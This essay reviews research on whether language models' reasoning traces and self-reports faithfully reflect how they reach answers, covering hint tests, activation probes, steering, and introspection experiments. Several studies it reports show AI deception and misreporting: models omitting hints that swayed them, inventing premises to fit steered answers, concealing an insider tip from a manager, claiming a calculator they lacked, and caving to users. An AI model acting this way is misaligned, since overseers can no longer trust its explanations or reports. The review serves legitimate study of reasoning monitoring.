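Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since any short text must leave out most of a model's computation. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the traces failed to acknowledge the hint. When they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one, so the traces had affected the answer in those cases.

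They also generated many traces for each question to see whether any would acknowledge the hint. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 traces acknowledged it was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 per cent for the other two models. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. A user normally sees one trace, and the chance that a single trace acknowledges the hint could be much lower than 90 per cent. If each trace independently had a 13 per cent chance of doing so, the chance for at least one of 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent.

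Their strongest evidence comes from combining prompts and traces from different runs. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, "old" the trace written without the hint, and "new" the trace written with it but not mentioning it. The hint's influence then has two parts:

direct effect = p(hint, old) − p(no hint, old)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new) − p(no hint, old)

The indirect effect measures how much the new trace favours the hinted answer after the researchers removed the hint. For the professor hint, it was above zero for all three models on all three question sets. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that these traces were not purely after-the-fact explanations.

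That conclusion is right in the sense that the traces helped to produce the answers, but it does not rule out rationalisation. A hint could lead a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, and that argument could then make the model more likely to choose B. The trace would have helped to cause the answer, even though the model wrote it to fit the hint.

An omission by itself therefore shows only that the stated reason is incomplete. Evidence of rationalisation has to come from what the model wrote. Reversed questions provide such evidence when the model changes its standards between questions to give the same answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) would keep using traces for communication and monitoring, but would not accept them as explanations without further checks. This position fits both sets of findings.

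### Different scoring methods give different rates

Researchers also disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint. A trace might mention that a professor suggested B and then argue for B on other grounds. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. The first was a keyword search. The second added a panel of three language models to judge the traces that the search had missed. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer. These were the acknowledgement rates, in per cent:

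| Model | Keyword search | Keyword search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two methods' results differed most for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the second gave 97.3 per cent and the third 53.9 per cent. Nearly all of that difference came from traces that mentioned the hint but, in Claude's judgement, did not rely on it.

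The choice of scoring method also makes it hard to tell whether models are improving. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues and between 74.8 and 94.8 per cent in Young's. The prompts and the model version also differed, but a change of scoring method could account for much of the rise. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model's answers and explanations can vary between runs, so a single run does not give a definitive score.

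### Can explanations predict what a model will do?

Hint tests become less informative as models stop following hints, because fewer answers switch and there is less to count. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids this problem by testing whether an explanation helps other models predict answers to similar questions. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Five other models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

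G = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, G is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30 per cent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions, G ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. G averaged 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas and 42.8 per cent for diagnosing diabetes.

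Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 6 to 9 per cent for the leading ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. The stated principle implied that the swap should make no difference, so it cannot fully explain the first choice.

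An explanation might help with prediction just because it is sensible. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. G fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models, and by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points across the five model families. Another model could therefore provide most of the benefit from the question and answer alone. The small remainder suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. The Gemma 3 models can't have got this information by rereading a reasoning trace, because they don't write one before they answer.

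## Can a model's internal activity show that the answer came first?

If a model has in effect settled on an answer before it writes its reasoning trace, its internal activity should already contain some sign of that answer. Planted hints can show what influenced an answer but not when it formed, so researchers record the activity just before the trace begins and check whether it predicts the final answer.

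### How a probe reads an answer in advance

A model processes each token in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a list of numbers, often thousands long. To train a probe, researchers give the model several hundred questions, record the list at the same point each time, and note which answer the model eventually gives. The probe learns to distinguish lists that came before a "yes" from those that came before a "no". The researchers then test it on new questions.

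*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses one of the simplest kinds, a difference-of-means probe. It takes the average activity for each answer and subtracts one from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is the direction that leads from a typical "no" to a typical "yes". The score for a new question with activity x is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

s = (x · w) / (|x| × |w|)

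Suppose the activity were only two numbers. Two questions that the model eventually answered "yes" had (5, 1) and (3, 3), which average (4, 2). Two that it answered "no" had (2, 3) and (2, 5), which average (2, 4). Subtracting the second average from the first gives w = (2, −2). A new question with activity (3, 1) scores (3 × 2 − 1 × 2) / (√10 × √8), or about 0.45, which points to "yes". One with activity (1, 3) scores about −0.45, which points to "no".

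The best cutoff between "yes" and "no" scores is not always zero, so researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require a cutoff. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. If two "yes" questions score 0.5 and 0.1, and two "no" questions score 0.3 and −0.4, the "yes" question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC also doesn't reward a probe for always predicting the more common answer. If 87 per cent of the answers are "no", a probe that predicts "no" with the same score for every question is right 87 per cent of the time, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

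### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the researchers tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four yes-or-no tasks. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from a short description, whether a behaviour was socially acceptable and whether a statement about sport was plausible. For each task, the researchers trained the probe on 500 questions and tested it on another 500. They shuffled which option letter stood for "yes", so the probe could not succeed by reading the letter. These were the AUROC scores just before the trace began:

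| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social behaviour | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The scores are lowest for logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. Writing a trace raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent, but only from 87.4 to 87.8 per cent on anachronisms. A model that needs the trace to work out the answer is unlikely to have the answer beforehand.

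### From reading to steering

A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the answer, but the model may not use that information. A barometer predicts rain, yet moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Steering tests for a causal role by moving the needle. The researchers added a multiple of w to the activity at every token the model wrote:

x′ = x + αw

In the two-number example, a strength of α = 1 turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), which raises the score from −0.45 to 0.45. If the model's answer also changes, activity along this direction can influence the answer rather than only correlate with it.

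A strong enough push in any direction might confuse a model, and a confused model would get about half of all yes-or-no questions wrong. The researchers therefore compared w with random directions of the same length at right angles to it. Steering along w changed more answers for every model and task. The difference was largest in the two biggest models, where random pushes changed fewer answers. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a later study of the same question, summarises the result as flipped answers in over half of cases.

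This supports a limited causal claim. Because w is the difference between the average activity for "yes" and for "no", a strength of 8 moves the activity by eight times that difference at every token. The experiment shows that the direction can control the answer when amplified, but not that it does so in ordinary use. The researchers also steered the tokens that state the final answer, so they may have pushed the model towards the "yes" option at the last moment without changing an earlier decision. They leave it to future work to stop the steering before those tokens.

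### Reasons for a steered answer

The researchers then looked at what the models wrote when steering led them to a wrong answer. In one case, a model steered towards calling a statement about Lionel Messi plausible wrote that Messi is a basketball player. GPT-5-mini judged whether each trace contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from what it said. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 of these judgements to check their consistency:

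| Reasoning in the trace | Number of traces |
|---|---|
| False premise, but the conclusion follows | 47 |
| True premises, but the conclusion does not follow | 40 |
| False premise, and the conclusion does not follow | 108 |
| Neither fault | 5 |

The judge must have made errors in the last row, since every answer was wrong. When GPT-5-mini judged the same traces again, it gave the same label 81.5 per cent of the time.

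False premises could be subtle. One question said that the golfer Mel finished above Ada, but the steered model wrote that this meant Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada could have come first. In a trace with true premises, a model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then called that same statement implausible.

The invented premises are close to post-hoc rationalisation, because the researchers know what pushed the model towards the answer and can see that the model gave a reason to fit. However, steering may have produced the false premise, which then produced the answer. That can't explain the answer in the trace about limes, because nothing in the written reasoning supported it. Traces with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so many of them probably show a disrupted model rather than one justifying an answer.

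### Does the same happen in reasoning models?

Developers train reasoning models specifically to work through problems in writing, which could make their answers depend more on the trace. When the researchers repeated the experiment on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe did well only on anachronisms, and even there steering changed almost no answers.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a different result with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In their tests, the models chose whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. A probe predicted this choice before the first token of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of test questions. Its predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and then recovered. The probe gave the same prediction before and after the reasoning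 over 80 per cent of the time.

Steering at the highest strengths flipped between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push. Steering along an unrelated direction flipped none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play music, but under steering its reasoning ended in a decision to set the volume to 100. When the researchers pushed this model towards tool calls on one of the tests, two judge models gave the same classification to 58 of the flipped decisions. In 53 of those, the trace contained invented facts, settings or user wishes that supported the call.

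Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that probes of activity recorded before the trace can also predict whether a model will reason towards an option suggested by a planted hint, including when this is hard to see from the trace.

### A settled answer or only a leaning?

Even when a probe predicts the answer with a high AUROC before the trace begins, the model may not have settled on that answer. It may only lean towards an answer that reasoning could still change, or the probe may be using features of the question to predict the answer.

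Before a model begins its trace, its activity depends only on the prompt and the weights, so it is the same every time the model receives that question. The answers can still differ, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. If a model ends with "yes" on seven runs out of ten, no probe applied before the trace can tell which seven. A probe can at most detect how strongly the model tends toward an answer.

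An answer can be easy to read from a model's internal activity in advance and still be easy to overturn. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the researchers replaced the reasoning for 50 correct answers per model and task with three dots. No more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models rarely needed the reasoning. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that implied the opposite answer, between 52 and 78 per cent of the answers on anachronisms changed, even though these were among the most readable answers in the study, with AUROC scores of at least 0.988.

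Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each stage of a model's reasoning trace, they predicted its final answer by using a probe that combined activity from many tokens, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by having another language model guess from only the text written so far. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the other model could predict the answer from the text. On hard science questions, all three methods improved at a similar pace.

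They measured this as the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved. A value near zero means the written reasoning and the readable answer developed together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The two values were closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show that an answer the probe predicts with high confidence partway through may already be settled or may still change. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe predicted the final answer with over 90 per cent confidence throughout. On a question about the programming language Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2 rose to 90 per cent. Once the reasoning text took account of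 the difference between the versions, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

On the recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout 215 of 522 traces. Changes of direction, such as backtracking or sudden realisations, were less than half as frequent per step in these traces as in the others. Expressions of doubt were therefore not just for show, although the researchers found no consistent link between when doubts appeared in a trace and when the probe's reading shifted.

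A stricter test of whether an answer is settled is whether it stays the same through the rest of the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts traces short at each step to find the point after which the answer no longer changes, and trains probes to recognise that point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe may read an answer the model does not currently favour. In its experiments, interrupted models usually began to give the correct answer consistently only near the end of the trace.

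Jo describes a possible case of reasoning overturning a model's leaning towards an answer. Qwen3-8B had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Just before the model stated its answer, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in walking and in 5 of 6 that ended in driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" 17 per cent of the time.

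Jo suggests that walking was the default and that long reasoning occasionally overrode it late. The oracle may also have been wrong about the six, as its answers were very sensitive to wording. Even when the activity came from tokens that stated the answer, it identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 runs when asked an open question, compared with 11 of 16 when given the two options. But runs with the same prompt all start from the same activity, so when some end in walking and others in driving, the difference must arise while the model is writing.

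### Clues in the question

An early probe reading may also reflect the content of the question. One of the anachronism questions describes a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. Recognising the mismatch nearly settles the answer, so a probe that detects it will predict the answer. When the researchers translated their probe directions into the words most strongly associated with them, many were meaningless fragments, but others included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social behaviour. They concluded that the probes detect general concepts like these rather than a specific record of the chosen answer.

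A useful check is to train a second classifier on the words of the prompt alone. If it predicts the answer as well as the probe does, the probe has revealed little about the model. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, made this comparison in a task where Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. It might speak, for example, to correct a mistaken date. These were the AUROC scores for predicting its decision:

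| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt only | 0.631 |
| Activity before the trace | 0.664 |
| Activity a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activity at the end of the trace | 0.976 |
| Activity before the answer, in a version trained to answer without reasoning | 0.997 |

Through the first three quarters of the trace, the probe did little better than a classifier without access to the model's activity. A weak probe is an unlikely explanation, because the same method easily found an early decision in a model that decides without reasoning (last row). On this task, the reasoning model does not seem to have written its trace to fit an answer it already had.

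From the activity before the trace, a probe could tell which of five kinds of gap needed filling, such as a factual error or a missing source, with about 51 per cent accuracy, against 20 per cent for guessing. The activity therefore contained information about the kind of situation, but no decision about what to do could be read from it. In a task where the kind of situation determines the answer, the same information would look like an early decision.

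The result comes from 196 examples, four points in the trace, and shortened conversations. In full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond what the words could explain, but it was much weaker than the signal after reasoning.

### Reading back what the model has written

By the end of the trace, the model has already written its reasoning. If the trace ends with an argument for staying silent, a probe may predict silence by picking up that argument, so the jump to 0.976 doesn't show that a hidden decision formed at that point.

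Mendi and Bent found signs of this in the reasons the model gave for speaking. In 89 cases, the model named a different kind of gap from the one in the dataset. At the end of the trace, a probe trained to recognise the true kind matched the stated reason in 40 per cent of these cases and the dataset's label in only 20 per cent. Before the trace, it did not match the stated reason more often than the label. If a probe's output matches an explanation after the model has written it, that is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is true.

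Changing the reasoning trace gives better evidence that it affected the decision. When Mendi and Bent replaced all the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3 per cent of decisions changed, compared with 27.7 per cent when they kept the first half of the real reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore had some influence, although much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format.

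A probe that seems to detect a model's final answer can also be picking up only the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes on the activity just before a model first named a wrong option. With Qwen3.5-4B on an artificial reasoning task, the probe trained to predict the option about to appear was right 96.6 per cent of the time. The probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1 per cent of the time, not much better than the 18.6 per cent expected from guessing.

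Han and colleagues also replaced the model's internal activity before it named one option with activity from before it named another. This changed which option the model named next in 70 per cent of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5 per cent. An intervention can evidently control what a model writes next without controlling its conclusion. This test was exploratory, and an earlier attempt to steer the final answer had failed its own check, so they draw no causal conclusion about how the model decides.

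Their results were reversed for Qwen3-8B on exam questions. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's own answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent, so it was not just working out the right answer from the question. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they could not tell which change reversed the result. But Mendi and Bent also used Qwen3-8B and found almost no early decision, which suggests that a model may settle on an answer early in some tasks and not in others.

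### Tracing the steps of a calculation

A probe can suggest that an answer came early, but it does not show how the model reached it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the steps inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model out of "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept, such as a sum that ends in 5. For a given prompt, they mapped which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They suppressed some of these features in the real model to check whether its output changed as they expected from the map.

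In one example, the researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. The map showed two calculations running in parallel. One gave a rough sum of around 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

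The explanation describes a correct method taught at school, but the map shows a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums through a separate process. No hint or preference caused the mismatch. As in the experiment with the tights, the explanation was the kind that people would expect.

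A second example comes closer to hindsight bias because the user gave the model an answer in advance. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, the value needed to get 4. The map showed that it had reached 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, although the trace presented 0.8 as a step towards that answer.

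When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for this backward step, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it gave the right value whatever the user suggested. When the cosine problem came with no suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the map showed no sign of a real calculation.

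Working backwards is sometimes reasonable. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words such as "rabbit" were sometimes active before it began the line, and changing those features changed the ending. A poet might well choose the last word first too. The cosine example is misleading because the trace presents a number taken from the user's answer as independent support for that answer.

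These examples show that a model can work this way, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from those successes. Their maps also leave out how a model picks which earlier tokens to use, so the researchers could not explain why the model used the user's answer.

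## Can a model report what it decided earlier and why?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but its internal activity showed that it had used a different method. We might say that a person who gave such an explanation was unconscious of how they had done the sum. Applying the word "unconscious" to a language model requires a definition that doesn't depend on whether models have experiences.

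### A testable meaning of "unconscious"

An influence on an answer is unconscious, in a testable sense, if it changes the answer but the person or model cannot report it, even when asked and given a reason to answer accurately. A person might be paid for accuracy, and a model might have a prompt or training that favours accurate reports.

Several findings about hints and labels meet only part of this definition. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the labels that swayed its verdicts, but nobody asked it about the labels. Mehta asked models directly about hints, but the models could reread the hints in the conversation. In Young's tests, models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning traces than in their final answers, so they could report at least some of what the answers left out. The players in the gem game come closer to the definition, because they earned points for repeating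 their choices accurately and still misremembered them.

A system may leave an influence out of its answer because it cannot report it or because it is concealing it. To tell which, researchers can keep the influence the same and change who receives the report or what depends on the report. If the system reports the influence to one listener but not to another, it was able to report it in both cases. If it never reports the influence, it may be unable to, or it may be concealing it consistently.

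In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) varied what the listener knew when questioning two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt cast the model as a trading system that had bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, then asked about the tip, and the model had to answer yes or no. Amy either already knew about the tip or knew only what the model reported. Gemma's preference for the concealing answer was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't already know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher, even with no money depending on the answer.

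The tip was in the conversation both times, so an inability to report it cannot explain the difference. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "yes" meant admitting the tip, but only 8 and 1 when "no" meant admitting it. A follow-up experiment did not show that the models were responding to what Amy might come to believe.

### People who defend choices they did not make

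The tights experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977 comes close to showing an unconscious influence in this sense. People preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs to the leftmost by almost four to one, according to the summary in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked directly. The participants had little to gain by hiding it, although some may have been embarrassed to admit such an arbitrary reason.

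In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they preferred, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

The effect also appears with opinions, which people may care about more than which of two strangers' faces they prefer. In a 2012 study, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to a survey on moral and political issues. People noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and some of those who didn't then defended the opposite of what they had said. Later studies found that the false report can change people's later preferences. Swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices,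 and reversed political answers shifted voting intentions.

Wu tried the same method on a task that AI developers pay people to do, which is to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Wu then used language models to classify the reasons they gave for the 200 swapped answers:

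| What the worker wrote | Number of swaps | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9.0 |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5 |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0 |
| Reasons too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5 |

The 42 cases in the third row are the clearest examples of people defending a choice they had not made. One worker had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The answer swapped in for it said Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The worker praised this as "specific and accurate information".

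Wu interprets the second row as a sign of implicit memory, in which people keep their original reasons without noticing the swap. But workers would have given the same reasons if they had written from memory and barely looked at the page.

The 91 per cent of swaps that went unreported is therefore an upper limit on how many went unnoticed. Nobody asked the workers whether the answer on the page was theirs, and someone doing a paid online task may not bother to dispute what the website shows. Nine people who had reported none of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. A 2025 study that measured people's pupils also suggests that some people register a swap without mentioning it. Many of the original preferences were probably also weak, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing judgements only 56 per cent of the time.

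### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu also tested 15 language models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, on 200 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, the model chose the answer it thought was better and explained why. In the next message, the user calmly thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger. The model's original choice and explanation were still in the conversation, so it only had to reread them to notice the user's mistake.

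Nine of the models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5 per cent of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 had called answer A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it wrote that A was focused and clear and that B was a confusing tangent. This was rare for DeepSeek-V3, which corrected the user in 99 of 100 cases in a pilot test.

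In a second version, the models answered with only a letter, without an explanation. Four of the 15 now accepted the false choice significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. One model accepted it less often, and six still corrected the user almost every time. Wu concludes that some models had been comparing the user's statement with their earlier reasoning, and that this is not real self-monitoring.

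But the letter was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 had not lost the record of its choice. It may have gone along with the user because it no longer had an argument of its own to contradict. In a third version of the test, the user correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested properly in this version, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent. These models had nothing to misremember, because the user had just told them what they chose.

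Like people, some models will defend a choice they did not make, but this doesn't show that they can't tell the choice wasn't theirs. Asking a model which answer it chose, without suggesting one, would be a better test of its memory. Even then, the model could answer correctly just by reading the transcript.

### A secret choice that did not exist

Shkolnikov tested what happens when the transcript contains no record of a choice. Shkolnikov gave the model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE", then asked several yes-or-no questions before asking which option it had chosen. The answers were spread across the ten options.

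The model could not have settled on a particular option before the final question. Shkolnikov's program wrote the word "DONE" and the answers to the yes-or-no questions itself, so the text, and therefore the model's activity, was identical on every run up to that question. If the model then answered 3 on one run and 7 on another, the difference arose when the program picked the answer token, even though the model reported its answer as an earlier choice.

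In another version, the prompt stated that the model's secret choice was option 8. Both models then assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When Shkolnikov asked for the value listed beside the option rather than its number, they gave the correct value in all 160 cases. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option itself and kept its answer in the conversation, its later answers matched that choice about 99 per cent of the time.

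The explanations followed the same pattern. When the conversation contained a choice but no reason for it, the models explained whichever option had come up. When the prompt also gave a reason, such as that the option was an even number, they repeated it. If random sampling selected the option, the model's later explanation may show why that option was likely, but not why it came up instead of another likely one.

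A person who secretly thinks of a number has chosen a particular one, even if they later forget it or lie about it. Hindsight bias similarly distorts a judgement that was actually made. In Shkolnikov's game, the model had made no earlier choice, so its answer was closer to pure invention. This also affects research that repeatedly questions models about a hidden choice. Luo and colleagues had earlier interpreted changing answers as a drift in the model's beliefs, but Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice existed and almost none when the prompt had fixed one.

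The argument is compatible with a model settling on something before it writes. If it would answer 7 on every run, its activity before the answer already determines that choice. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar result from asking Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, a sport or an invention and explain why it is interesting. Over 50 attempts at each question, the version trained as an assistant chose the same few topics much more often than the version without that training. A model can therefore carry an intention that its text doesn't state, as long as the earlier text is enough to produce it, but it can't carry the result of a random draw that nobody has written down.

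### Can a model consult its earlier activity?

When a model writes a token, it can use its stored activity at earlier tokens as well as the words themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models use this activity to judge what they meant to say.

Lindsey sets four conditions for counting a self-report as introspection. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a language model may fail this condition, because it may only be repeating its training. Third, the state must influence the report internally, which rules out a model that works out its state by reading its own output. Fourth, the model must have registered something about the state before describing it. A model that reports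 thinking about love only because something pushed it towards the word "love" fails this condition. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence on the fourth condition.

In the main experiment on earlier intentions, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then wrote the model's answer for it (called prefilling), using a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude Opus 4.1 normally replied that it was an accident.

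Lindsey repeated the test after adding a pattern of activity associated with "bread" at the tokens of the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The model now often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for having thought of it. In one case it noticed that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it.

The text was the same in both versions, so the model's verdict must have depended on its earlier activity. Lindsey ran the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern after the prefilled word, at the tokens of the question about intention, did not have the same effect. As a further control, Lindsey compared the patterns for the matching word and an unrelated word, and the matching word's pattern reduced the model's denials more. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

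This is good evidence that a model can use more than the transcript when it reports what it meant to say. It also shows a way to produce choice blindness by altering a model's internal activity. The model drew on its earlier activity, which contained a planted sign of the word, and accepted a choice it had not made. The reason it gave was a confabulation, since the word was there only because Lindsey had inserted it.

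G. and Lindsey followed this up in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to answer a question and then say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When they asked it to think of a food but began its answer with "Haggis is", it usually detected the prefill. They then replaced its stored activity at the question with activity from a question that asked it to describe haggis. In four of the five topics they tested this way, the probability that it reported a prefill fell below 1 per cent, and in the fifth it fell to 16 per cent.

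The reverse also worked. When the model had chosen its own topic, the researchers replaced the stored activity with activity from a question about another topic, and the model wrongly reported a prefill. They produced this error in all eight subjects they tried, although the replacement did not work at every point in the answer.

Researchers could make the replacement after the model had finished its answer and still change its verdict on whether it meant what it wrote. The model therefore doesn't seem to keep a running record of this. It makes the comparison when someone asks, similar to how people reconstruct an old estimate.

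But the replaced activity came from a question that named haggis, so the change may have altered how the model interpreted the question rather than what it had intended to answer. An answer about pizza looks out of place after a request to describe haggis, whether or not the model wrote it. Lindsey's experiment is less open to this objection because the model could still copy the original sentence accurately at the strengths tested.

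Newer models can recognise some changes to their earlier answers, but they can also respond to a change without reporting it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without identifying the altered text as not its own.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting one.

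One of the failures fits the testable meaning of "unconscious" well. After Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, the model replied that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept was affecting what it wrote, and the prompt had asked it to report such an influence. The prompt gave it no reason to hide the concept, and it mentioned the ocean openly.

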